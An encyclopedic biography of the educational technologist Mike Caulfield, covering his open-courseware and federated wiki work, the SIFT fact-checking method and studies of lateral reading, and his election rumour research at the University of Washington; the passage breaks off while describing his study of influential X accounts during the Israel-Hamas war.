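# Mike Caulfield: career and work in web literacy, misinformation research and AI-assisted fact-checking

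## Educational technology, open courses and wikis, 1997 to 2016

Mike Caulfield is an American educational technologist who works on how people check what they read online. He devised SIFT, a four-step method for doing so, and wrote the book *Verified* with the education researcher Sam Wineburg. According to the *About* page of his blog, Hapgood, he is manager of Academic and Collaborative Technology at the University of Washington Bothell. He came to fact-checking after spending most of the two decades before 2016 building teaching software, promoting free course materials and experimenting with wikis.

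The dates below come from Hapgood and from two biographical notes, EDUCAUSE's *Mike Caulfield* and EdSurge's *Michael Caulfield*.

- 1997: begins work in educational technology
- 2000 to about 2003: Cognitive Arts, on online courses for Columbia University
- By early 2008: Keene State College, New Hampshire, where he becomes interim director of technology for College Advancement
- 25 August 2008: first director of community outreach, OpenCourseWare Consortium
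- By November 2009: Keene State College again, as an instructional designer
- 25 March 2013: director of blended and networked learning, Washington State University Vancouver
- From 2021: research scientist, Center for an Informed Public, University of Washington (a post he has since left)
- Now: manager of Academic and Collaborative Technology, University of Washington Bothell

Until about 2016, Caulfield worked mainly on open educational resources and the tools for sharing them, and afterwards mainly on information literacy and web literacy. Open educational resources are teaching materials that anyone may use, copy and adapt free of charge, such as lecture notes that another teacher can rewrite for a different class. Information literacy is the ability to find information and judge how far to trust it. Web literacy is the same skill applied to the open web, where no librarian or editor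 has chosen the material.

### First projects, Keene State and Blue Hampshire

Caulfield taught composition before he moved into educational technology. In the Persona Project of 1997, students in English composition classes wrote and maintained an online encyclopedia, four years before Wikipedia launched. Transcript Media, which ran from 1997 to 2000, offered public-domain educational material to school teachers. Caulfield recalled in *My new job with the OpenCourseWare Consortium* (2008) that in 1999 he persuaded his employer to put its pre-literacy software, the GameGoo games, online for free. They were among the first commercially produced educational games on the web to use Flash, then a common animation program.

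Caulfield next worked for Cognitive Arts, which built courses around learning by doing. He was a senior engineer on its simulation-based curriculum for Columbia University. He dates that project to 2000–2002, while EDUCAUSE extends it to 2003. In a post from early 2008, he wrote that he had left the company almost five years earlier, which suggests he left in 2003.

At Keene State, Caulfield helped launch KeeneWeb, a set of campus WordPress blogs focused more on community and outreach than on coursework. He also wanted students to stop doing pretend projects. In an early Hapgood post, he asked what would happen if, instead of building "yet another fake bookstore", students wrote something like WikiScanner, a tool that exposed which organisations were anonymously editing Wikipedia. He suggested that statistics students could examine government spending.

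In November 2006 Caulfield founded Blue Hampshire, an online community for progressive politics in New Hampshire, with the bloggers Dean Barker and Laura Clawson. His *About Blue Hampshire* (2006) describes a site for discussion, original reporting and grassroots organising. The founders had covered that year's congressional race between Paul Hodes and Charles Bass on earlier blogs, where one of Bass's senior aides, pretending to be a liberal, wrote to discourage people from backing Hodes or giving him money. Blue Hampshire grew to 5,000 members, and Democratic presidential campaigns posted on it heavily.

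Caulfield left in early 2008 to start Citizen Keene, a local information site. He attributed the move to a confusing vote on a local school bond and his promotion to a directorship at a public college. In *Salamander Crossing*, Caulfield (2008) was amused by the change of scale, from the front pages of national newspapers to the volunteers who carry migrating salamanders across New Hampshire roads.

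### Open courses

The OpenCourseWare job combined Caulfield's organising and programming, and he called it "essentially community organizing and movement politics (sort of)" for education. OpenCourseWare is the free publication of university materials arranged as courses. MIT opened its site in 2002 with 50 courses and had 1,800 by autumn 2007. The Consortium became a nonprofit in July 2008. It had about 200 member universities, 22 of them in the United States, when Caulfield was interviewed for The EDU Ledger's *Knowledge at No Cost*. He said one aim in the United States was to interest state governments in funding the work directly, since China, Vietnam and the United Kingdom increasingly treated open courses as national infrastructure.

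In the same article, Laurence Moran, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, criticized MIT's biochemistry notes, which referred to textbook diagrams that copyright kept off the site. He called online lectures without the diagrams "completely useless". MIT's Steve Carson replied that the notes still gave a chance to people who would otherwise have none. Caulfield later complained that even with the legal permissions in place, teachers seldom reused each other's open materials, because a borrowed text rarely fitted the course they were teaching.

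By November 2009, Caulfield was again writing about projects at Keene State (Caulfield, 2009). Civic themes ran through this second period. That month he wrote again about a widely reported civics test in Oklahoma, in which most students supposedly could not name the first US president, and used the word "fraud" in the headline. His *Publications and Public Courseware* lists several talks on "eCitizenship" in 2010 and 2011 for the American Democracy Project, a programme of US state colleges, and a 2012 workshop for librarians on why critical thinking is hard to teach.

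### Washington State University Vancouver

Caulfield announced in *I'm Changing Jobs* (2013) that he would start at Washington State University Vancouver on 25 March 2013. A former Keene State colleague had become chancellor there. His job was to work out how digital and networked learning could improve teaching on a traditional campus, and to find outside partners for the university. He described the daily work as a mixture of training teachers, designing courses and planning the campus's use of information technology.

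Much of the field was then focused on MOOCs, massive open online courses that companies such as Coursera offered to anyone. With Amy Collier, Caulfield studied what they called the "distributed flip", in which campus teachers assign MOOC materials outside class and use class time for other work. He also checked the industry's figures. A press release for Course Signals, software that warns students at risk of failing, claimed that taking two classes with it raised graduation rates by 21 percent. Caulfield replied that people who have had more car accidents also live longer on average. A longer life leaves more time for accidents. Similarly, students who stay enrolled have more chances to take a Course Signals class, so the raw comparison cannot show that the software kept anyone in college.

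### How copying works in federated wiki

Caulfield (2014), in *The Answer to Project-based Work in MOOCs is Federation*, traced his interest in wikis to a series of failed and partly successful course projects. One was Water106, which was meant to have classes from several institutions write together about water. Somebody had to own the shared site, set its permissions and support everyone else's teachers. Instructors also needed to grade each page as the student had left it, which they couldn't do if outsiders changed it first.

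Ward Cunningham, who invented the wiki in 1995, had designed a "federated" wiki that avoided both difficulties. In an ordinary wiki, everyone edits the same copy of a page on one server. Users of a federated wiki each keep a separate site, and to change somebody else's page they "fork" it, which means they edit a copy and leave the original unchanged.

Caulfield (2014), in *Federated Wiki, explanation as of April 2014*, worked through the idea with the help pages that college technology offices write for their teachers. Dozens of colleges were writing the same guides from scratch. A single shared manual would not do, because each college wanted its own local examples, teachers took comfort in a local site, and the authors disagreed about the tools. His alternative went like this:

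1. Each college installs a wiki on its own site and joins the federation.
2. When an author saves a page, the software stores it on the author's wiki and notifies the other members.
3. Each of the other administrators rejects the page, files it as a draft, edits and posts it, or accepts it along with the author's future changes.
4. If one of them corrects the page or splits it in two, the software notifies everyone again, and they choose again.

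The system, Caulfield's own adaptation, would keep track of who wrote what. He and Tim Owens were building it on a program called DokuWiki. Cunningham's software had no one-click installation and worked badly with JAWS, a screen reader for blind users. Caulfield thought the human problem was harder, because if twenty colleges sent out every correction, sorting through the updates might take longer than writing the guide.

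In Cunningham's version, the reader's browser fetches pages from many sites and shows them as if they were one wiki. Matuschak's *Federated wiki* describes how strangers come to collaborate through it. B follows A and forks a page, C sees B's copy and builds on it, and A then notices C's work.

In his 2014 keynote *Federated Education*, Caulfield argued that a wiki should seek consensus only after ideas have had time to develop. His example was the Wikipedia article on Kate Middleton's wedding dress. Another editor marked it for deletion as trivial about sixteen minutes after it went up, and the dispute continued even after Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales argued for keeping it. Caulfield objected that a newcomer with a small fact has to defend it for all time before anyone has had a chance to develop it. "You want the consensus engine, eventually," he said. "But you don't want it at first."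 In a federated wiki, the page would survive on its author's site, and other people would show agreement by copying the version they preferred.

He called this a hypothesis worth testing. Downes (2014), in *OLDaily*, a newsletter on online learning, thought it "quite a good proposal" with many merits. The software dates from 2011, but Matuschak finds that it has had little adoption and calls its official list of featured sites "pretty dispiriting".

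### The Garden and the Stream

Caulfield gave his best-remembered talk of this period, a keynote at Stanford on 16 October 2015, after a year of keeping a federated wiki that held close to 1,000 articles. *The Garden and the Stream* (Caulfield, 2015), the text of the talk, begins with a news report after a mass shooting in Oregon, which cited a study linking gun ownership in a state to mass killings there. Caulfield, a self-described standard liberal, was delighted. A year earlier, he said, he would have tweeted the link with a damning summary, and other liberals would have retweeted it to show that they were good liberals too.

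This time he made a wiki page for the finding, which took about 45 seconds. He then tracked down the study and added it. He looked for something to connect it to and remembered his own page on the "suicide belt" of the American West. When he reread that page, it complicated his view. Many sociologists attribute the region's suicides to its white, middle-aged population. States with many white men would tend to have both more guns and more suicides, so demography might partly explain the link between the two. He added that doubt to the page.

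From this he drew a contrast between the Stream and the Garden. The Stream is the web as a timeline: Twitter, Facebook, email and most blogging, where each item replies to earlier ones and makes sense only to people who know the conversation. The Garden is the web as a space, where pages link to each other by subject, in no fixed sequence, and the people who maintain them keep revising them. His model was the memex, a desk-sized machine that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. Its owner would hold copies of documents, annotate them and join them in trails that others could take over and extend. Caulfield argued that the web, often described as Bush's idea come true, worked well for conversation but left out the essential part of the memex, because readers could not add links to a page on someone else's server, rewrite it or keep a copy to work on.

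Caulfield thought this harmed education. When a colleague who taught state and local government wanted to drop the textbook, he searched for free material on how local subsidies affect development. The top 50 Google results included journal articles and blog posts arguing about subsidies, but no clear, balanced explanation that a teacher could assign. This was one search on one topic, but it illustrates how a web full of opinion can be short of teaching material. He said "We should be ashamed" when comparing English Wikipedia's roughly 31,000 active editors with the billion people on Facebook.

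An early commenter on the published talk objected to the shaming, writing that not everyone has something useful to give the general public and that some people tend gardens outsiders never see. Caulfield had conceded that he loved the Stream and had called the contrast a useful fiction, but he said the web was badly out of balance.

Years later, the talk gained a second audience among people who publish linked, unfinished notes on personal websites, a practice they call digital gardening. Caulfield says he is considered the founder of that movement. Appleton largely supports this claim in *A Brief History & Ethos of the Digital Garden*, writing that if anyone is the original source, it is Caulfield. She also traces the term to Mark Bernstein's 1998 essay *Hypertext Gardens*, which Caulfield cited in the talk, and says the idea spread more widely from late 2018, when Tom Critchlow and others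 began to build on it.

Caulfield also says that the founders of Notion and Roam, two note-taking programs, have credited his federated wiki work as an inspiration. His own account is the source for this claim. Appleton counts Roam's users among the early digital gardeners and recommends Notion as a tool for digital gardening, which shows that the programs and the movement shared an audience but not that the founders drew on Caulfield's work. *What is the "Garden" approach to the Internet?*, a history of the talk's reception drafted with the AI model Claude, places both programs in a later wave of tools and quotes neither founder.

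### Wikity and the turn to civic questions

In the talk Caulfield had urged programmers to build these ideas into ordinary tools, and within a month he had a prototype. *Federated WordPress* (Caulfield, 2015) showed WordPress pages that readers could copy to another site with a record of who wrote them. He had noticed that users of federated wiki first ask whether they want a copy, then whether it links to anything of theirs, then whether it needs a note, and only then think about editing it. So he put a quick annotation box beside the copy function and hoped people would copy as casually as they retweet.

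The prototype became Wikity, a free WordPress theme. In *Wikity on GitHub*, Caulfield (2016) recommended it to teachers as a replacement for the learning journal. Its short description was "social bookmarks, wikified". Unlike an ordinary bookmark, which points to a page, a Wikity card names one idea or piece of evidence, so a single article can yield several cards. The user links the cards together and expands them over time. One reviewer, in *Thoughts on Wikity for WordPress*, praised the attention to detail but found it odd that Wikity was a theme, since a plugin could have kept the cards separate from a site's other posts.

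Caulfield reported in *Wikity, One Year Later* (2016) that he had spent about 300 hours on Wikity and learned the programming language PHP for it. He had over 2,000 cards and used Wikity daily, and his central server hosted 127 sites. But the people who tried it, including some he paid to test it, liked it for an hour and felt no urge to return the next day. He wrote that bookmarking and summarising felt "a bit like broccoli" compared with the instant reward of a retweet.

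Caulfield said that the most important part of the project became trying to understand why Twitter and Facebook kept users when Wikity did not. He had been filing notes on trolling, empathy, advertising and social media culture from the start, and they ran to more than 500 pages when he exported them. During the 2016 US primaries, he grew alarmed at how the platforms polarised opinion and helped spread conspiracy theories and fake news.

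He published this account on 20 November 2016, twelve days after the presidential election, when many people were becoming interested in fake news. His earlier writing shows that he already was. The gun example dates from 2015, and before Wikity existed Caulfield had described "affinity posting", in which people post to show which group they belong to, with little interest in informing anyone. By the end of 2016 he was working with others on tools and teaching materials to help people see what their feeds didn't show them, and on places where they could check sources together.

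## The Digital Polarization Initiative and the SIFT method, 2016 to 2021

In December 2016, Caulfield announced the Digital Polarization Initiative, or DigiPo, a project to teach US college students to check online claims. He led it from Washington State University Vancouver for the state colleges' American Democracy Project. He wanted it to address four problems that he thought were related:

- Algorithms, and people's own habits on Twitter and Facebook, narrow the range of opinions and ways of life they see.
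- Fake news has become normal, and can supply its readers with an entirely separate set of facts.
- Harassment and mob behaviour bully people with minority opinions into silence.
- Governments sponsor hacking campaigns that leak material in order to weaken trust in democratic institutions.

Caulfield chose "digital polarization" as a catch-all for these trends, partly because hardly anyone was using the phrase, so the project could define it. He also liked the double meaning, since computers work in ones and zeros and social media offers similar either-or choices, such as whether or not to like or share a post. The phrase had some use in the 1990s, around the time of Benjamin Barber's writing on technology and democracy. Barber warned in 1998 that digital media split knowledge into niches and left people little common ground. Caulfield thought Barber was too harsh and still considered the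 web a force for good on balance.

The first activity continued his work with wikis. Students would research news stories and common claims, then post their findings on a public wiki, which Caulfield called a "student-powered Snopes" after the fact-checking site. He imagined them checking whether El Niño explained that year's warming, or whether giving up bacon cuts the risk of bowel cancer by 20 percent. A wiki suited the work because contributors have to summarise what a community knows instead of arguing their own case. He planned to open the project to students in January 2017.

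Between ten and twelve colleges took part in the formal pilot. Caulfield gives ten in his list of publications, but he said twelve in an AACE interview, *Improving Civic Discourse by Fostering Web Literacy*, which dates from September 2018 or later. Most of the teachers who used his materials never joined the pilot, since he gave all the materials away for free.

### The textbook and two awards

Caulfield drafted the textbook *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers* over the Christmas holidays and released it free in February 2017. In it, he complained that courses either asked students to look at web pages and think about them or taught students to publish their own, and that neither approach prepared them for claims arriving through social media. He offered specific techniques instead, such as recovering a deleted page, spotting an impostor's Twitter account, or checking whether the weather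 in a viral video matches the weather in that place on that day.

MERLOT, a collection of free teaching materials, gave *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers* a prize in July 2018 as the best work of 2017 in its information and communication technology category. The book's page on Check, Please!, part of an archive of Caulfield's projects, lists the prize as the 2018 MERLOT Classics Award.

The second award came in October 2018 from a competition run by the Rita Allen Foundation and the research institute RTI International. According to RTI International's *Projects to Reduce the Spread of Misinformation Awarded $100,000*, judges chose six finalists from more than 75 proposals. Washington State University received $25,000 for "Let Me Fact Check that for You". A user would paste in a web address, answer a question or two and get an illustrated guide to checking that claim, ready to post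 in an online argument. RTI counted the project among three winners, with a top award of $50,000, while Caulfield lists himself as a runner-up. The money paid for Check, Please!, a short online course that any teacher could copy and modify.

### Lateral reading and the case against checklists

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it, instead of judging it by its own contents. Caulfield took the term from Sam Wineburg, later his co-author, who had studied professional fact-checkers with Sarah McGrew at Stanford. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) summarises what Wineburg and McGrew observed. When fact-checkers met an unfamiliar site, they opened new tabs to look up who was behind it, and they looked over the search results before clicking on any. Historians and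 college students rarely left the site. Students tend to read "vertically", judging a page by its logo, domain name, list of references or how scientific it looks.

The people who make a website control all of those features. They have much less control over what everyone else has written about them.

Colleges had been teaching something closer to vertical reading. The best-known method was the CRAAP test, a checklist whose letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Sarah Blakeslee, of California State University, devised the acronym in 2004 because she couldn't remember the usual criteria. The full checklist has 27 questions that a student should answer before accepting a source as good.

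In *A Short History of CRAAP*, Caulfield (2018) applied the CRAAP test to an article that accused Julia Ioffe, a critic of the Kremlin, of errors in her reporting on Russian journalists. The article was recent, relevant and well written, it cited its sources extensively, and its purpose appeared to be fact-checking. But it came from the fact-checking unit of RT, which experts regard as a Kremlin propaganda outlet. A reader who looked up the publisher first could have skipped the other questions.

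A careful student might have looked up RT when the checklist reached "authority". Caulfield's evidence that students don't do this was a small 1998 study by Ann Scholz-Crane, who asked students to evaluate two flawed websites and told them they could use the whole web. Only 7 of 25 noticed that the press release on an organisation's site had been produced by that organisation. She found no student who left the original document to identify an author, though all four librarians she used for comparison did. Students without the checklist were already applying the same criteria, with little success.

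Caulfield traced those criteria to libraries. In 1978, health professionals held a series of meetings and drew up a list of standards for choosing printed material, including accuracy, currency and point of view. Librarians applied similar standards to websites in the 1990s and then taught them to students. He concluded that colleges had spent almost twenty years teaching people to read the web using rules for deciding which reference books to buy.

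### From four moves to SIFT

The 2017 textbook replaced the checklist with four "moves":

1. Check for previous work, in case a fact-checking site or Wikipedia has already answered the question.
2. Go upstream to the source of the claim.
3. Read laterally about that source.
4. Circle back and start again with better search terms if the trail becomes confusing.

A student could stop as soon as one of the moves gave an answer. When President Trump claimed that police deaths had risen 56 percent from 2015 to 2016, Caulfield searched four fact-checking sites at once. The *Washington Post* had already found the figure essentially true, so he needed no further moves.

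Caulfield added a habit, "check your emotions", because people are least likely to verify the claims that anger or delight them. His example was a tweet stating that the Nazis had killed Senator Chuck Schumer's great-grandmother, which circulated after Trump mocked Schumer's "fake tears" over refugees. Caulfield asked whether readers knew the claim was true before they passed it on.

The wording of the moves changed as teachers used them. In *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, published on 12 May 2019, Caulfield (2019) gave them the form that most people now know.

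| 2017 textbook | DigiPo lessons | SIFT, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Check your emotions (habit); circle back | Check your emotions (habit); circle back | Stop |
| Read laterally | Investigate the source | Investigate the source |
| Check for previous work | Look for trusted work | Find better coverage |
| Go upstream to the source | Find the original | Trace claims, quotes and media back to the original context |

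Caulfield merged the emotional habit and "circle back" into "Stop", having come to see them as the same advice: stop reading, stop reacting and work out what you need to know. Lateral reading was no longer a separate move because it was the basis of at least two of the others. He also added the word "context" to the last move, since a claim in a respectable newspaper may lead back to a worse original source, such as a junk journal or an unsupported tweet.

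Caulfield intended the acronym as an answer to CRAAP and expected people to object that SIFT was just another checklist. He replied that SIFT is a short list of things to do, unlike CRAAP's long list of things to consider and rate.

Caulfield (2019) explained each step that June in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*. Stop applies at two points. When readers first reach a page, they ask whether they know the source and its reputation, and if they don't, they hold off reading or sharing it. Later, if checking starts to take too much time, they stop again and remember what they wanted. Someone who only wants to repost an article may need to know little more than whether the publication is reputable, while a researcher may have to verify individual claims.

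Investigating the source takes about a minute. Caulfield wanted readers to know beforehand if a Nobel laureate had written an economics article, or if the dairy industry had made a video about the benefits of milk. Knowing this doesn't settle whether the laureate or the dairy industry is right, but it helps readers interpret their claims.

Finding better coverage means leaving the page to look for other reporting when the claim matters more than its source. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, it may be quicker to look for the best available reporting on koalas than to research the foundation. Caulfield's example for breaking news was the false report of Morgan Freeman's death, which social media users post about once a year. A Google News search settles the question in ten seconds, because several outlets would report a real death.

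Tracing is for material that has lost its context, such as a clip of a fight that leaves out how the fight began. The textbook gives the example of an article in The Blaze, a conservative news site, that was rewritten from a Daily Dot story. Caulfield thought it pointless to assess The Blaze's author or publication date, because The Blaze had gathered none of the information. He advised students to click through to the Daily Dot, check the author and date there, and perhaps go further back to the Daily Dot's own sources.

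### What students learned

Brodsky and colleagues, with Caulfield as a co-author, tested the DigiPo lessons at one of eleven participating campuses, a large, open-admissions public university in the northeastern United States. Four instructors each taught the lessons in at least one section of a first-year civics course and the normal syllabus in another. The DigiPo sections had 136 students and the comparison sections had 94. The DigiPo students spent six class sessions on fact-checking and received three online assignments.

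All the students judged four online items before the lessons and four different ones afterwards, rating how far they trusted each item and explaining why. Some of the strangest items were reliable, including a report that a school district had armed its students with rocks, so a student could not do well by distrusting everything. The researchers gave full marks only to students who had checked other sources and reached the right judgment.

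Before the lessons, only 7 percent of all students earned full marks on even one item. Afterwards, the DigiPo students earned full marks on an average of 1.07 items out of four, and the comparison group on 0.03. The lessons clearly worked, since the comparison group's scores hardly changed, but 39 percent of the DigiPo students still earned full marks on none of the items. The DigiPo students did best on the items labelled as fake news, where 44 percent succeeded, compared with 14 percent on tweets and videos from advocacy or industry groups.

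The researchers scored students' written answers but did not watch them search, so some of the gain may reflect students learning what to mention. The final test also came only about two weeks after the last lessons. The students' own accounts of their habits were unreliable. Before any teaching, they reported using lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often".

A later trial at the same institution found that students recognized lateral reading as a strategy more often than they used it. Brodsky, Lodhi and colleagues (2022), in *Fact-checking Instruction Strengthens the Association between Attitudes and Use of Lateral Reading*, followed 157 students through an online SIFT course in spring 2021, this time without a comparison group. By the end, students picked lateral reading for about three of four answers when given a choice of strategies, but they used it on an average of 1.34 of five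 actual items, up from 0.31. Students who completed more assignments, and those who read better, were more likely to use it.

The largest test took place in Canadian schools with CTRL-F, a seven-hour course from the civic education charity CIVIX. Caulfield had made videos for CIVIX since 2018, and its *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation* (2021) credits him with co-designing the materials and training the teachers. He lists nine two-hour workshops between August 2020 and February 2021.

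Pupils in grades 7 to 12 took the course during the 2020–21 school year. CIVIX reported that they read laterally 11 percent of the time before the course and 59 percent afterwards. The share of correct answers that cited meaningful context rose from 9 to 50 percent. At the start, only 6 percent could identify the agenda behind an advocacy group's website. CIVIX's *The Evidence* describes one pupil who, before the course, trusted the American College of Pediatricians, an anti-LGBT group, because its site had contact details and few advertisements. After the course, the same pupil looked up an anti-vaccine group on Wikipedia and rejected it.

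CIVIX counted 2,324 pupils. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) counted 2,278 in their journal article, *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, which Caulfield did not co-write. They compared 316 of these pupils with 287 others in classes that the same teachers taught without the course. This comparison is better evidence that the teaching caused the improvement than the rise from 11 to 59 percent, which is a before-and-after figure for the whole programme. CIVIX reported no decline in lateral reading on 994 delayed tests, taken on average six weeks after the course. That is more reassuring than a result after two weeks, as in the college study, although fewer than half of the pupils took the delayed test.

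Teaching lateral reading also worked in a trial that did not use Caulfield's course. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a randomised study across an urban school district, in which pupils who received the lessons became significantly better at judging whether online material was credible.

### Cynicism and willpower

Caulfield worried that lessons about misinformation could do harm. He told AACE that the biggest problem among his students was a belief that the truth could not be known. They overestimated how much of the news was fake but still fell for simple hoaxes. He called this "gullible cynicism" and said he wanted students to question more efficiently, not necessarily to question more. His impression from teaching, for which he offered no figures, was that many students became less tribal once they had another way to sort information. A student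 who would once have trusted a video because it blamed Democrats for lost coal jobs might now notice that the coal industry had made it and look for a better source.

A 2025 study by Pimentel, Richey and colleagues gives some support to the worry. According to the summary in Check, Please!'s *SIFT*, teachers trained seventh and eighth graders to evaluate science sources online, but the pupils' performance barely improved or became worse, and they grew more sceptical of all news, including accurate news. The same page lists research published in *Nature* in 2024 on a different danger, that searching for more information can strengthen a false belief when most of the results come from poor sources.

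The librarian Mandi Goodsett raises a broader objection in *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026). She accepts that SIFT and lateral reading help students evaluate sources more accurately, but says students must remember and want to use them while scrolling through feeds that algorithms have filled with tempting material from influencers they feel close to. Many are also confident that only other people get fooled. She argues that habits change more easily when people change their surroundings, and cites research in which students who put their phones in another room studied better than those who relied on self-control.

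Goodsett would therefore start before SIFT's first step, "stop." Librarians would teach students how platforms select what they see, help them choose reliable news sources in advance, and encourage them to spend less time on social media.

Caulfield had answered part of this objection years earlier, when he told AACE why he kept the checks so short. He thought twenty 30-second checks a day would do more good than two five-minute ones, and compared fact-checking to brushing teeth, which works better as a quick daily routine than as a thorough job every weekend. With practice, in his view, a check should need no more thought than a glance in the mirror before changing lanes. He also doubted that everyone needed the habit, since enough people checking might protect the rest, as with vaccination.

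Short checks take less willpower, but a reader still has to notice that a claim needs checking. The college results support Goodsett on this point. Many students failed to check successfully even when an exercise asked them outright how far they trusted each item, a prompt they would not get on Instagram. Caulfield acknowledged that his team could not follow students outside the classroom. Goodsett concedes that her alternative takes effort too, because students who trust influencers as much as journalists have little reason to rearrange their feeds. Its advantage is that much of the effort comes at the beginning instead of with every post.

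Her proposal also returns to an aim from DigiPo's first announcement, in which Caulfield wanted students to understand the mechanisms and biases of Facebook and Twitter. The lessons colleges tested focused on checking claims. When Brodsky and colleagues asked the 2021 online class how the internet contributes to political polarisation, students showed no more awareness of the causes after the course than before it.

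## Misinformation research at the University of Washington and the book Verified, from 2021

Caulfield still worked at Washington State University Vancouver when he began helping the Center for an Informed Public (CIP), which studies misinformation at the University of Washington. Researchers in information science, law and engineering founded the CIP in 2019. According to his profile in The Conversation, Caulfield was part of the CIP team that tracked false and misleading claims about voting during the 2020 US election for the Election Integrity Partnership, a nonpartisan group of research organisations.

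The university's Information School made Caulfield an affiliate instructor in May 2021. In June, the Center for an Informed Public announced a $1 million gift from Craig Newmark Philanthropies for rapid-response research on election misinformation, and in August it advertised for a research scientist to run such a programme. The center announced on 8 October that Caulfield had the job. While there, he also helped lead a National Science Foundation project on teaching SIFT and lateral reading to adults.

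He still held the post in early 2024, when the University of Washington's *War in the Middle East Lecture* (2024) listed him among the CIP's speakers for 6 February. He probably left within months. *Being Sensemakers* (Tomson, Starbird and colleagues, 2025) describes a research scientist who had worked on the 2020 and 2022 elections, was on the team in winter 2024 and then left. The CIP hired a research manager that summer to take over the election project. The description fits Caulfield, but the passage doesn't name the scientist. Neither the passage nor Caulfield's own *About* page gives a reason for the departure.

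### How rapid-response research works

Rapid-response researchers study a rumour while it is still spreading and publish soon enough for journalists and election officials to use the results. They define a rumour as a story that is unverified when people share it, so it may turn out to be true. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads deliberately for money or political gain.

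Caulfield worked on the partnership's 2022 round as well as its 2020 one. He is a co-author of Schafer, Duskin and colleagues (2024), in *ElectionRumors2022*, which documents how the team covered the 2022 midterm elections on Twitter:

1. Automatic collectors saved tweets containing election words such as "ballot" or "fraud", 446 million of them in all.
2. Fifteen undergraduates, working in daily shifts, searched Twitter and logged any new claim that could cost people their vote or cast doubt on the result.
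3. Seventeen researchers took over the leads. They looked for news coverage, fact-checks and official statements, and discarded duplicates and claims that had barely spread.
4. For each remaining rumour, they combined keywords, accounts, links and dates into a search query that pulled the matching tweets out of the collection. They could then see how far the rumour had travelled and who had spread it.
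5. They published the main findings in blog posts and Twitter threads.

In autumn 2024, a CIP team working on a similar model took about a week to publish an explanation after an undergraduate logged a claim that Democrats would cheat with overseas ballots. Tomson and colleagues report that the team mapped the claim's spread, had a law student study the relevant statute and phoned an expert on election technology.

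After the midterms, the researchers reviewed the rumours they had collected and kept 135 that were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. These accounted for 1.81 million tweets, 88 percent of them retweets. To test the queries, two of the researchers read samples of tweets for each rumour. They judged that the queries had matched 99 percent of the most-retweeted tweets and 96 percent of a random selection to the right rumour.

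Rumours about Arizona made up 42 percent of the posts. The largest, with 224,384 posts, was about machines in Maricopa County that failed to scan ballots on election day. Traffic then fell by more than four-fifths in about 24 hours, whereas in 2020 election rumours had kept people's attention for weeks after the vote.

Right-leaning accounts wrote 79 percent of the posts and left-leaning accounts 18 percent. Schafer and colleagues classified each account by the prominent accounts it retweeted. Arizona explains part of the gap, since over half of the right-leaning posts were about that state, compared with 14.7 percent of the left-leaning ones. Even without Arizona, right-leaning accounts posted more than twice as much. The project covered only rumours about how elections are run and votes are counted, so these figures do not measure which side shares more falsehoods in general. Because Twitter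 limited data collection, the team missed about 12 percent of retweets overall and 20 percent in election week.

The partnership's work drew political attacks and lawsuits, partly because it had reported some rumours to social media companies. Tomson and colleagues link the attacks to the 2020 and 2022 rounds, in which Caulfield took part, but do not single him out. The University of Washington supported the CIP financially during the lawsuits. The Stanford Internet Observatory, the CIP's partner in both rounds, had wound down by June 2024, and the CIP covered that year's election without formal partners.

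### Rumours and evidence

The team also tried to anticipate rumours. In October 2020, Caulfield was a major contributor to an analysis of what to expect on election night. Some states count postal ballots after in-person ones and others count them before, so the lead could swing between parties during the count. The team warned that people who wanted to discredit the result could present this ordinary shift as fraud.

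Seven weeks before the 2022 midterms, Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of forecasting into a general framework in *10 Factors That Shape a Rumor's Capacity for Online Virality*. They started from an old idea in rumour research, that a rumour's strength depends on how important its subject is to people, multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. Other factors included distrust of officials, emotional appeal, support from influential accounts and deliberate manipulation. The rumours most likely to spread would combine something familiar with something new. For example, people already know the story of discarded ballots, but a new location, such as a ditch or dumpster, gives them a reason to share it again.

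Two of the factors concern evidence. A rumour spreads more easily when it comes with a photograph, a video or a witness, especially an "accidental witness" who seems to have stumbled on wrongdoing. It also spreads more easily when many people can add evidence, for example by photographing their own ballots or combing through public records. Often the evidence is real but people have misread it. The team had repeatedly seen a sinister explanation for something odd but harmless, such as postal workers putting ballots in a drop box, spread long before the innocent one reached the same audience.

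The framework gave election officials and analysts questions to ask, but no formula for combining the answers and no test of how well they predicted anything. Its authors expected to revise it. The 2022 data include a good example of its point about evidence. The Associated Press accurately reported that Colorado had mistakenly sent about 30,000 noncitizens postcards encouraging them to register to vote, and explained that the postcards did not let them register unlawfully. Some users treated the report as a sign of a plot, and the resulting rumour spread in 45,951 tweets.

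Cases like these led Caulfield to disagree with people who describe the present as a "post-truth" era. In KUOW's *Tips for sorting online fact from fiction*, he said that people now share more evidence for their beliefs than ever. If so, the problem is often that the evidence doesn't support the claim. His slides for *Understanding Argumentation* present misinformation as a failure of argument, using a photo of a $78 meal that supposedly proves food prices are out of control. Caulfield asks whether the picture shows a burger at an airport or elk and calamari. The price could be real and still be weak evidence of what most people pay for food.

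In *The open argument must be fed*, subtitled "When everything is evidence, discourse can get a bit stupid", Caulfield (2023) discussed Steven Milloy, a Fox News commentator who assured viewers that the wildfire smoke covering New York posed no danger. The air quality index had passed 400 in places, a level at which health departments tell people to stay indoors.

### The "new elites" of X

Caulfield's most widely reported study at the CIP appeared on 20 October 2023, less than two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel. With Mert Can Bayar and Ashlyn Aske, he examined which accounts people saw when they followed the war on X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company a year earlier and put its data behind a paywall that few researchers could afford, so the team needed a new method.

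According to Gizmodo's *Meet the 'New Elites' Who Control Twitter's Israel-Hamas News*, the researchers collected posts from 7 to 10 October that had at least 500 likes and mentioned words such as "Gaza", "Israel" or "Hamas". They added up the views for each account, took the top ten, and removed Musk, the US president and a Spanish-language account. They compared the remaining seven with the six largest traditional news accounts on X. The averages below come from CTech's *X factor*.

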